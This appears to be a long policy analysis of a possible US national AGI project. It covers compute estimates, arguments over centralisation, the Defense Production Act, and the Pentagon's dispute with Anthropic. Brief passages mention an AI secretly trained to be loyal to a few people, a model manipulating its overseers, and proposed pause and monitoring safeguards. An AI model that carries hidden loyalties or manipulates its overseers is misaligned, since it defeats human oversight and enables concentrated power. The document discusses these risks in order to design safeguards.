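### An Apollo programme instead

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argues that the Apollo program is a better model than the Manhattan Project. Chessen studies the geopolitics of AGI at RAND, and Martell was the Pentagon's chief AI officer. They describe the Manhattan Project as secret, military and devoted to a single use, and Apollo as a public, civilian program that produced technology many industries could use.

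Their programme would spread AI through schools and small businesses and build civilian applications such as personalised teaching. It would fund research into alternatives to today's models, safety and security work, and a national data store. It would also expand electricity production and conduct careful diplomacy with China.

Chessen and Martell worried that the public would not trust a secret military project. They thought nuclear power had lost the public's trust because people still associate it with weapons, though by their count it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years. They also doubted that the United States would win a contest to build enormous projects, since China excels at construction on that scale. China planned to build 150 nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and they estimated that its power generation grows five times as much each year as America's.

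The trust argument is plausible, but naming the programme after Apollo might not reassure Beijing much, since Apollo was also a race against a rival superpower. Most of the seven aims concern how widely Americans would use AI, following Ding's view that breadth of use decides which country gains most. More electricity, better data and new lines of research might help American companies build stronger models, but the other aims would do little to keep them ahead in a takeoff lasting months.

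### What the Genesis Mission does

The US government's closest equivalent to a national project is the Genesis Mission, which the Trump administration launched in November 2025. Its executive order calls it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy leads the mission, according to *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an article by the student Benson Pham for the Alexander Hamilton Society. The mission aims to combine the department's 17 national laboratories, federal supercomputers and large scientific data sets into one AI platform that speeds up scientific discovery.

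This is a project to use AI for science. Pham thought it had no way to bring in private companies' ability to build at scale, and he proposed adding a National AGI Consortium. Companies would hold most of its board seats and match the government's funding. The consortium would arrange power connections and shared computers, and fund research that no single company has enough reason to pay for, such as ways of testing models.

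Pham took much of this design from SEMATECH, a consortium that 14 American chip companies formed in the 1980s when Japan was overtaking them. The companies and the Defense Department split its $200 million yearly budget evenly. By the early 1990s American chipmakers led the world again. Pham credits SEMATECH with the recovery, though Japan's economic troubles probably helped.

Pham's consortium could not build its own AGI, just as SEMATECH could not sell chips. American companies would therefore still race each other, and the consortium would try to make all of them faster.

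### Whether China has one project

Among China's state programmes, Pham lists the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, five-year plans by individual cities, and a national investment fund of one trillion yuan (about $138 billion), which he describes as aimed at frontier AI. The fund runs for 20 years, so its spending would average about $7 billion a year.

None of these is a single effort to build the most capable model. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI each released leading models in 2026, and several of them published the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy to increase global dependence, "backed by state policy and capital". Even if that is right, the strategy is to spread AI, and a government that wanted one secret project to pull ahead would be unlikely to let companies give away their best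 models.

USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how open models fit China's industrial strengths. Cheap models make it easier to use AI in factories, logistics and robots, and this use generates real-world data. On this account, China's policy resembles Chessen and Martell's programme more than the commission's own 2024 proposal.

Beijing can still make its companies act together when it chooses, as it did when it kept them from buying the H200 for months. But it would have less computing power to pool than Washington. UA.News' *US Commission* (2026) reports that the commission's 2026 report found the gap in computing power still significant, mainly because of export controls. A secret merger is possible, but a large one would be hard to hide if well-known companies' researchers and chips disappeared from public work.

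### How large a project could be

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how large a training run a project started by the US government could complete by the end of 2027. It assumes that the project has politicians' support, takes over most private AI compute, and spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak.

They estimated the size of the training run from the money:

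1. At its peak in the 1960s, NASA received about 0.8% of American GDP, or $244 billion a year today. About 80% of the project's money would buy hardware.
2. An H100 does about 22 billion 16-bit operations a second for each dollar of its price, and hardware improves by about 30% a year. Three years of spending would buy the equivalent of about 17 million H100s.
3. A 100-day training run would get about 40% of the chips' maximum speed, and 8-bit numbers would double the operations. The total is about 1.2 × 10^29.

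Berg and Ho then repeated the estimate using Nvidia's sales. American buyers already had about $99 billion of AI hardware, after allowing for wear, and were on course to buy about $230 billion more each year. That would come to 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. On the assumptions in the third step, these would perform about 2 × 10^29 operations, although Berg and Ho give a figure nearer 3 × 10^29 there. Their headline estimate is 2 × 10^29, about 500 times the operations used to train xAI's Grok 3, the largest run up to then.

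Training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace a 500-fold increase takes about four and a half years, so companies would reach it around the end of 2029, about two years after the project.

Two years of fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by 16. Extra money accounts for little of this, because American companies were already on course to spend nearly as much on hardware as the Apollo share. Berg and Ho estimated that putting all the chips under one organisation would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, which is worth about a year of growth. The remaining factor of three or four comes from giving almost all of those chips to one training run. Companies normally keep many chips for experiments and for serving customers, so gaining the second year would mean suspending most other uses of AI chips in the country for 100 days.

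Berg and Ho estimated that a national project would also need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity in one place, more than New York City's average use of 5.7 gigawatts. Power companies had recently planned 8.8 gigawatts of gas plants for 2027, and Berg and Ho thought the government could concentrate new plants near one site, using the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. They named existing projects in Abilene, Texas, and Homer City, Pennsylvania, as alternatives.

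The power estimate looks low because Berg and Ho included the 40% utilisation rate in it, apparently assuming that a chip working at 40% of its maximum speed draws 40% of its maximum power. Chips waiting for data can draw a good deal more than that. At full power, the whole cluster would need about 18 gigawatts, twice the output of the planned gas plants.

Berg and Ho raised other doubts themselves. Companies usually do a series of smaller training runs before a very large one to learn what will go wrong, and more money cannot shorten this sequence much. Berg and Ho thought the need for these smaller runs partly explained why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took so long. A war over Taiwan could create the political will for a national project and also cut off its chips.

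### The same comparison with 2026 spending

Private spending has since passed the historical precedents. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The table uses the GDP implied by Berg and Ho's figures, about $30.5 trillion, but actual 2026 GDP is a little higher, so the companies' share of GDP is a little lower than the table shows.

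| Spending in one year | Share of US GDP | In today's money |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| Four companies' plans for 2026 | 2.4% | $725 billion |

Chessen and Martell gave 0.4% for both government programmes. They may have averaged Apollo over several years, while Berg and Ho counted NASA's whole budget in its largest year. By either measure, the four companies planned to spend at least three times as much. They planned to spend the equivalent of a year's share of the Chinese fund every three and a half days, and more each day than SEMATECH spent in its lifetime, without adjusting for inflation.

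The $725 billion also covers warehouses, ordinary cloud services and data centres abroad, but spending a third of it on American AI compute would be enough to match Apollo's share.

A government that added another $244 billion would therefore increase the total by about a third. If that bought a third more chips, the gain would equal two and a half months of growth at the usual rate of fourfold a year. If only half of the companies' spending is on AI, the gain would be about four and a half months. These estimates are high, because TSMC's output is limited and a new buyer with that much money might mostly raise chip prices.

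Pooling compute would help more than the extra money, and it might cost the government less. IFP's estimate implies a little over three months of lead for each doubling of compute, so four or five times as much compute would add about seven months. Copying would probably cancel half of that gain. The lead over China, now about six to eight months, would grow by three to seven months.

If four American companies with equal compute merged, their project would have four times as much compute as each had alone. If four Chinese companies with equal shares of their country's compute merged too, the largest Chinese project would also grow fourfold, and the ratio between the two countries' largest projects would be about what it was before either merger. The United States would still have more compute, but pooling would not have increased its relative lead.

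Compute also does not guarantee good methods. Moonshot AI matched Grok 4 with perhaps a ninetieth of the training compute, by Epoch's estimate. If the leading American company backs the wrong method now, a domestic rival is about two months behind it. A merged project would leave the country without such a rival to fall back on.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is a rough research note on whether it would be desirable to centralise Western AGI development, either by merging the existing projects, nearly all of them American, or by closing all but the leader.

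Under a national project, companies would no longer have to release models early for fear of one another. Forethought suggested this gain might be small, because teams inside a project also compete and regulation could restrain separate companies too. A national project would also end companies' competition to look responsible, which leads them to publish safety research and examine one another's models.

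A longer American lead would make it easier to slow down at the most dangerous point. However, a project that existed to beat China would be politically hard to pause. China might also speed up in response, or try to slow the Americans by blockading Taiwan.

Forethought expected pooled compute to speed up a national project, and bureaucracy and reduced innovation to slow it down, but could not tell which effect would be larger. China might centralise more quickly and efficiently, which would shrink the American lead.

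A single project has fewer systems to secure, more money to spend on each and closer help from intelligence agencies. But it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier, before its defences were ready. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones combined.

A single project would have no competitor able to expose its mistakes and no commercial reason to sell its best AI, so people outside the project would get weaker AI, and get it later. The project would probably also be closer to the president than any one of several companies could be. In Forethought's view, this concentration of power would make a coup easier. For example, someone could train an AI to be secretly loyal to a few people, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover it.

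Forethought's strongest conclusion was that nobody should be confident either way. Its best guess was that one project would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. It thought how well a project was designed mattered more than how many projects there were.

It also denied that centralisation was inevitable. If a training run costs $100 billion and AGI earns $250 billion, two companies could each pay for a run, split the revenue and still make a profit, so rising costs would not necessarily leave only one company. Governments could stop a leader from pulling too far ahead by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as computing power. They could also become closely involved through defence contracts without merging the companies.

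### Replies to Forethought

Several readers disagreed with Forethought's emphasis. One thought the most important effect of centralising would be to slow progress massively, citing fusion research, which had many projects in the 1960s and then put most of its money into one type of reactor for half a century. Another replied that fusion had lacked the right magnets and materials, so the field may have concentrated on one reactor type because the problem was hard. The Manhattan Project is weak evidence either way, because hardly anyone in America was building a bomb before it, whereas an AGI project would have to reorganise an existing industry.

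People who expect a single national project to slow AI development could oppose it because they want to beat China, or support it because they want more time to make AI safe. Forethought doubted that general incompetence was a good way to gain time.

Another reader thought Forethought was too optimistic about protecting several companies, since a thief needs to break into only one. If three companies each had an independent 20% chance of losing their models in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 49%. A single project would be safer unless its own risk were higher than that, though this comparison overstates its advantage because the thief might get only the third-best model. Forethought replied that the government could impose strict security on all the companies. So far the government has relied mainly on voluntary safety promises, which makes that reply less convincing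 than it was in 2024.

Forethought's conclusion also depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI altogether, since it matters much less who built the AI if the AI itself ends up in charge. Forethought put this risk below 10% and acknowledged that a higher figure could change its conclusion.

### Brakes for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, took no position on whether the government should run such a project, and asked how to make one safer. She proposed seven features:

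- **Reporting.** Technical teams report dangerous abilities at regular intervals, after each set increase in compute, and whenever a model shows an ability on a fixed list.
- **Pauses.** Staff and leaders can both stop a training run.
- **A board.** Congress gives technical experts binding authority over decisions such as whether to train a new model.
- **Auditors.** They check how the project manages its risks, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe.
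- **A geopolitics division.** It follows rivals' progress and plans for crises such as the theft of the weights.
- **A verification team.** It develops ways to check that countries are keeping any agreement to limit AI.
- **A plan for automated research.** The board sets limits on what AI researchers may do without people.

She described the pauses in most detail. Any worried member of the technical staff could stop a run at once through a designated contact, who would not interact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might then have an hour to write a justification, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. The president could also order a halt. For urgent warnings, she suggested copying the intelligence agencies' CRITIC system, which in its first year cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the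 White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour.

A model would also have to pass checkpoints before and after its main training, before anyone used it in-house, and before it gained new permissions. At each checkpoint, the team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. Nuclear regulators, for example, want reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Work would continue only if a supermajority of the board approved.

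A single project had one clear advantage over separate companies, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, because it could set one safety threshold for everyone and keep to it. Anthropic's safety policy let the company relax its own safeguards if a less cautious rival was overtaking it. The advantage holds only for domestic rivals, since China could still put the same pressure on the project's board that competitors now put on companies.

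She also concluded that pauses would probably be necessary, because nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. Pauses would conflict with the purpose of a project that Congress has set up to race. If pooling added three to seven months to the American lead, one or two long pauses could use up that gain. A project that trained models faster might then reach AGI no sooner than the companies would have, but with more time to check its models.

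## Whether a government could take over a company's lead

A government that wanted a national project would first have to acquire what the companies have. It might want only to use their best model, or it might also want the model's weights, the computers that train the next model and the people who know how to build it. American law makes access to the model much easier to get than the rest, but a lead depends mostly on the computers and the people.

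### From contracts to ownership

| Method, from mildest to strongest | What the government would get | Legal basis in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Use of the model on agreed terms | Ordinary purchasing rules; the company can refuse |
| Equity stake | Income, and perhaps a vote or a veto | The company's consent |
| Priority order | Use of the existing product ahead of other customers | Defense Production Act, a well-established power |
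| Compelled supply | Use on the government's terms, and perhaps a say in who gets compute | Defense Production Act, largely untested |
| Ownership | Weights, computers and buildings, but not staff | Probably a new act of Congress, with compensation for the owners |

A government can gain a lot from a contract alone. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes how the military uses Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. Once Anthropic has supplied this advanced model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, it cannot read the military's questions, change the model or switch it off. But the supplied model does not improve, and only Anthropic can train its replacement, so the military would fall behind if the company stopped supplying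 new versions.

An equity stake would bring the government money more than technology. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies, and he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under one proposal OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", while Anthropic was not taking part, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes two other versions. Non-voting shares would pay citizens part of the profits, and "golden shares" would let the government veto decisions that threatened public safety. A veto might stop a dangerous release, but neither kind of share would require anyone to build a better model.

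Outright ownership would be much harder. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do this without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Congress could nationalise an AI company by law, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the owners. Goble reports in *Socialism Promises Equality. Fascism Demands Obedience. Both Oppose Liberty*, a newsletter article opposed to nationalisation, that Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public on 18 November at $83 each. Buying only those shares at that price would cost about $81 billion.

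### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the US government an option between contracting with a company and owning it. Congress has to renew the Act periodically. The extension in force in early 2026 ran through September of that year, so any order after that would depend on another renewal.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that one of the Act's two core powers lets the president put the government's orders ahead of a company's other orders. Officials use this power routinely, including for software. Applied to Anthropic, it would put the government's requests to Claude ahead of other customers' requests.

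The president can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. During the Korean War the government used this power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. Presidents have barely used it since, although the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

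The government's power depends largely on whether the company already makes the product it wants. By default, the regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply. Some government agencies have said the government can use the Act to force a company to make new products, but the former military judge James Baker objected that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant this. Courts have recently been sceptical of officials who claim vast powers under unclear laws.

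If the government wanted Claude without the limits in Anthropic's contracts, officials could argue that this is the same model on different terms, since its weights and abilities don't change. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. Rozenshtein thought that neither argument was certain to win, but that the Act's broad wording about conditions tended to favour the government.

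The government's case would be weaker if it told Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the safeguards, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Officials could point out that the Defense Production Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compared this demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one such request, saying that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The Act is a stronger basis than the law the FBI used, because Congress wrote it to compel production. But forced retraining might violate the company's freedom of speech if courts treat how it trains a model as expression.

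Rozenshtein did not consider an order to hand over everything needed to build Claude's successor, including the training methods. By his reasoning, that would be an even harder case, since Anthropic does not sell this to anyone. The Act also gives the government power over companies, so an order to Anthropic would not stop its researchers from resigning.

The Defense Production Act applies more easily to compute than to know-how. Chips are scarce and interchangeable, much as aluminium was in 1951, and data centres clearly count as facilities under the Act. In *AI 2027*, officials plan to use the Act to give the leading company its competitors' data centres. A government might therefore find it easier to pool the compute of several American companies than to make one of them share its methods.

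### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under contracts that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. In late 2025, while the two sides were discussing a new platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

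On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's abilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

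Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He also expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months during the changeover.

Rozenshtein pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other. An order under the Act would have treated Claude as essential to national defence, while the label treated it as too dangerous to use. He also thought that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour, but the threat did not change it.

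The government argued that soldiers should not depend on a supplier that might refuse to help in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its rules. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the military needed "full access" to any model in its sensitive systems, and that operational control belonged to the president and the department, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

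Anthropic had answers to some of these concerns. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation in question. The disease researchers had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. But the general worry is reasonable. A government that relies on one company's model for war has given that company some power over how it fights, even if the company has never used that power.

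### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A defence purchasing law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose sabotage counts | An "adversary's" | "Any person's" |
| First ruling | 26 March: the judge blocked the government's actions | 8 April: the court let the label stand for the time being |
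| Main ruling | 27 August: the actions were unlawful | 25 September: the label was lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case. To prove unconstitutional retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected what it had said, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for that response. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had said nothing.

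The government argued that refusing the contract term would have created the same risk whether or not Anthropic made the dispute public. Lin was not persuaded. The restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and officials first mentioned the label after the dispute reached the press. The government had also conceded that it would still worry about Anthropic secretly altering its models even if the company signed. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally approved the label, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

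By then the government had also dropped its main technical argument, that Anthropic could use a backdoor to interfere with Claude after the military had installed it. Lin found that Anthropic had no such access and that the law behind the label did not allow such a broad boycott. She also held that the government should have given the company a chance to respond first. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, and said the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

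The Washington judges gave national security more weight. In April they balanced what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military AI during a war. Trump appointed two of the three judges, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

Their September ruling relied on the second law's broader wording. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit military operations even if the company never touched the model afterwards. The majority did not require hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought this law required hostile intent, as the other one did, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's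 Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The courts could reach different answers about the label because the two laws define the risk differently. Their disagreement about the government's motive is harder to reconcile, because both examined the same events and largely the same documents.

The Pentagon has kept the label. It set 30 September as its deadline for ending all work involving Anthropic, and the Washington ruling lets it exclude Claude from its own contracts. But Lin's order still blocks the wider boycott that Hegseth announced, so a company that makes aircraft for the Pentagon can use Claude in its unrelated business.

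On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, calling the official reasons a pretext because Hegseth had announced the label four days before he formally approved it (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government replied that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major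 cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

### What the label could and could not achieve

The label could do Anthropic serious harm. The company told Lin that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns. But the label gave the government no new access to Claude, and officials still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, while the label was in force under the second law, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using Claude Mythos.

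Hegseth could cut off Anthropic because he had other suppliers. He told Amodei so, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. If several American companies are about two months apart, a government that falls out with one can get a model almost as good from another, so it has little reason to seize anything. But if one company is eight months ahead of everyone else, the government would have no good substitute, and the company would know it. The pressure to use compulsion would therefore be greatest under firm-level locality, when the company would also have the most bargaining power.

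Chinese companies would find it much harder to sustain such a dispute. A 2017 law requires every organisation and citizen in China to support the state's intelligence work. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a seat on its board, which is close to the golden share that Kim describes. The Chinese government could probably gain the use of a company's model, and perhaps its weights, faster than Washington could, but it would still need the company's researchers to build the next model.

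### Whether the researchers would stay

Goble argues that a government that seizes a company gets the building but loses the people who knew how to run it. She is making a general case against socialism and offers no evidence about AI laboratories. But the argument applies to them better than to most businesses, because today's best model will be about level with its American rivals in two months if nobody improves it, while a steel mill can run for years with the same equipment.

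Some researchers would have strong reasons to leave. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, says that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. These people would be unlikely to stay if the government seized their company in order to move faster. Others might welcome a national project with proper security. Nobody knows how many would leave, because no government has seized a leading AI company.

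If researchers resigned after a government took over their company, the damage to the country's lead would depend on where they went. Suppose the government seizes company A, which is two months ahead of company B at home and eight months ahead of company C abroad. Half of A's researchers resign, and its progress slows to half its former speed. B would catch up with A in four months, and C would take 16. When B caught up, it would still be six months ahead of C, so the country would have lost only two months of its lead. If the researchers joined B, the country might lose even less.

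The result would be worse if the government had merged A and B first. If half the researchers left the merged project and it slowed in the same way, C would catch up in 16 months and the country would have no other company to fall back on. A government that seized one laboratory could lose that laboratory's lead but keep most of the country's, while seizing all of them would make the whole national lead depend on researchers staying.

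Automated research could eventually remove this limit. If AI systems did all the work of improving AI, whoever controlled the weights and the computers could continue that work without the researchers. In August 2026, Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's measured research work, under human supervision.

If AI did a quarter of the work and researchers were already busy with the other three-quarters, losing half of those researchers would still halve the company's speed. The human part of the work would take twice as long, and the AI's share would have to wait for it. The loss would shrink only if AI could take over the departing researchers' tasks.

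A seized model might also be less obedient than its new owners expected. The Washington judges accepted that Claude's training could make it refuse military tasks. To change this, the government would have to retrain the model, and the people who knew how might have left.

Full automation would remove a political check as well as a technical one. In *AI 2027*, employees' protests save the chief executive's job, but a threat to resign would have little effect if AI could do the employees' work. Aschenbrenner worries about a chief executive who no longer needs staff, and the same worry would apply to a president who had seized the company.

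### Arguments for and against public ownership

Calls for public ownership came from several directions in 2026. Ackerman compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argued that oligarchs should not control it when people's jobs, freedom and lives depend on it. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own more than the shares that OpenAI might donate. Some of Trump's supporters also favoured government stakes. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), the journalist Mike Masnick called them hypocritical because they had spent years accusing Democrats of socialism. His criticism suggests that public ownership has support in both parties, though it does not show that the idea is a bad one.

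Kim offers a precedent. During the First World War, President Wilson had the government start building a dam and chemical works at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, to make explosives. In 1921 Henry Ford tried to buy the factories and lease the dam, but Congress turned him down. The government later created the Tennessee Valley Authority, which extended public control over electricity in the region. Advocates now want similar public involvement in computing, power and data, and in AI models used for national defence.

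The precedent supports building public data centres more than taking over a company, because the government already owned what Ford wanted to buy, whereas AI companies paid for their own computers and hired their own researchers. A public data centre would give the government compute without a legal fight or a wave of resignations, but the government would still need researchers to use it.

The case against comes partly from people who oppose government control of any industry. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argued that every major technological revolution brings calls for the government to manage or own the new technology, always for the same reasons, such as safety, security, jobs and sharing the wealth. Those reasons can still justify government ownership. The American government has owned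 its nuclear weapons since it first built them, and few people think private companies should own them instead. Thierer's objection is stronger for a technology that offices and hospitals use every day, because one owner would then control a tool that most of the economy depends on. Forethought's concern about concentrated power applies here too.

Governments can achieve many of the stated aims of nationalisation without it. A government that wants to share the profits can tax companies or hold shares in them. One that wants to prevent disasters needs the power to stop a training run or a release, and Amodei himself suggested on 30 November that Congress consider granting that power. One that wants AI for its army can usually buy it from whichever company accepts its terms. Taking over a company makes most sense for a government that wants to direct the research itself and beat a foreign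 rival, but that government would also suffer most if the researchers left.

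## Whether a government would notice a rapid takeoff inside a company

A government cannot take over a company's lead, or bargain over it, unless it knows which company is ahead and by how much. Bostrom discussed this problem in a passage of *Superintelligence* quoted in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (Carrigan, 2023). He thought intelligence agencies were hardly looking for promising AI projects in 2014, presumably because almost nobody expected superintelligence soon. In his view, the agencies would probably start watching if prestigious scientists came to expect it soon, and a government could quickly nationalise any project that made enough progress.

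How hard this would be depends on what the government wants. To keep track of the leader, it might need to watch only the few best-funded projects, but to prevent all such work, it would also have to watch many small groups and individuals. One reader of Grace's guide to the book pointed out that, unfortunately, governments would therefore find it easier to outrace small projects than to ban them.

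Bostrom also thought AI research would be harder to watch than a project with expensive equipment, because it needed only a personal computer. This argument is weaker now that the leading companies are well known and build data centres that use as much electricity as a city. But officials may still not know how good a company's unreleased models are, or how much of its research those models do.

Carrigan called Bostrom politically naive, partly for assuming that technology firms had no close ties to national security agencies. The Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic support him on this point. But a military user of Claude Gov learns little about the model Anthropic is training next.

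### What missing papers revealed in 1942

Governments have sometimes learned of secret research by noticing that scientists had stopped publishing about it. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a Red Army lieutenant, looked through foreign journals for papers on nuclear fission. According to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on the subject for two years. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet programme.

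Physicists had created this silence on purpose. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how one group tried to restrict knowledge of chain reactions in the spring of 1939. It took more than a year to get others to agree.

Besides Flyorov's letter, Stalin had reports from Soviet spies on the Western work. In September 1942 the Soviet government ordered its scientists to resume uranium research. The army recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western project, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Missing papers could suggest that a project existed, but they couldn't show how close it was to a bomb.

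The gap in publications was evidence of a secret bomb project because physicists normally published. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Soviet officials had put the chance of such a project at 5%. With a project, publication would stop 90% of the time, and without one, it would stop 5% of the time. The officials should then have raised their estimate to about 49% when they noticed the gap.

Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that a company has begun a takeoff in-house, and they see that it has stopped releasing new models. Companies hold models back for many reasons. If a company in a takeoff would certainly stop releasing them, and half of other companies would too, the estimate rises only to about 9.5%. Anthropic has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it is better at spotting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That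 is an ordinary reason, and a company in a takeoff could give it too.

The Manhattan Project also kept secrets from much of its own government. Its leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about stopping spies, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war contracts, stopped asking about the project's sites at the war secretary's request. He learned about the bomb only after he became president in April 1945, when Soviet agents had already been passing on its secrets for years. If Harris and Harris are right that Chinese intelligence knows more than American officials about OpenAI's work, something similar may be happening now.

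### What outsiders can see

Officials can learn a good deal about an AI company without its help, but mostly about its resources.

| Sign | What it tells officials | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | The most compute the company could use | Whether the chips serve customers or do research |
| Electricity and construction | Where the data centres are and roughly how large | What runs inside them |
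| Hiring | Which skills the company wants | Whether a fall in hiring means that AI is doing the work or that money is short |
| Spending and revenue | Whether the company is investing ahead of its sales | How good its unreleased models are |

Suppose a company has a million chips and uses half to serve customers and half for research. It then moves 300,000 chips from serving customers to running AI systems that do research. Its research compute has risen by 60%, but its chip orders, power use and staff numbers have not changed. Customers might notice slower answers or higher prices, though they would probably blame a shortage.

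A better training method would be even harder for a government to detect. Moonshot AI matched Grok 4 with perhaps a ninetieth of the compute, so officials who had judged the two companies' models by their chips would have been badly wrong.

The US government does not collect all the information that could help it notice a rapid takeoff. Under the November chip rule, it receives monthly reports on some chips that American companies use in countries such as Malaysia. The 2023 executive order would have given it information about large clusters in the US, such as those in Texas, but Trump revoked that order.

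Anthropic's share sale in November will make its finances easier to follow, since listed companies must publish quarterly accounts. These can appear up to 45 days after the quarter ends, so investors may wait more than four months to learn about spending at the start of the quarter. The accounts will show how much the company spent on research, but not how much progress the research made.

### What companies have to report

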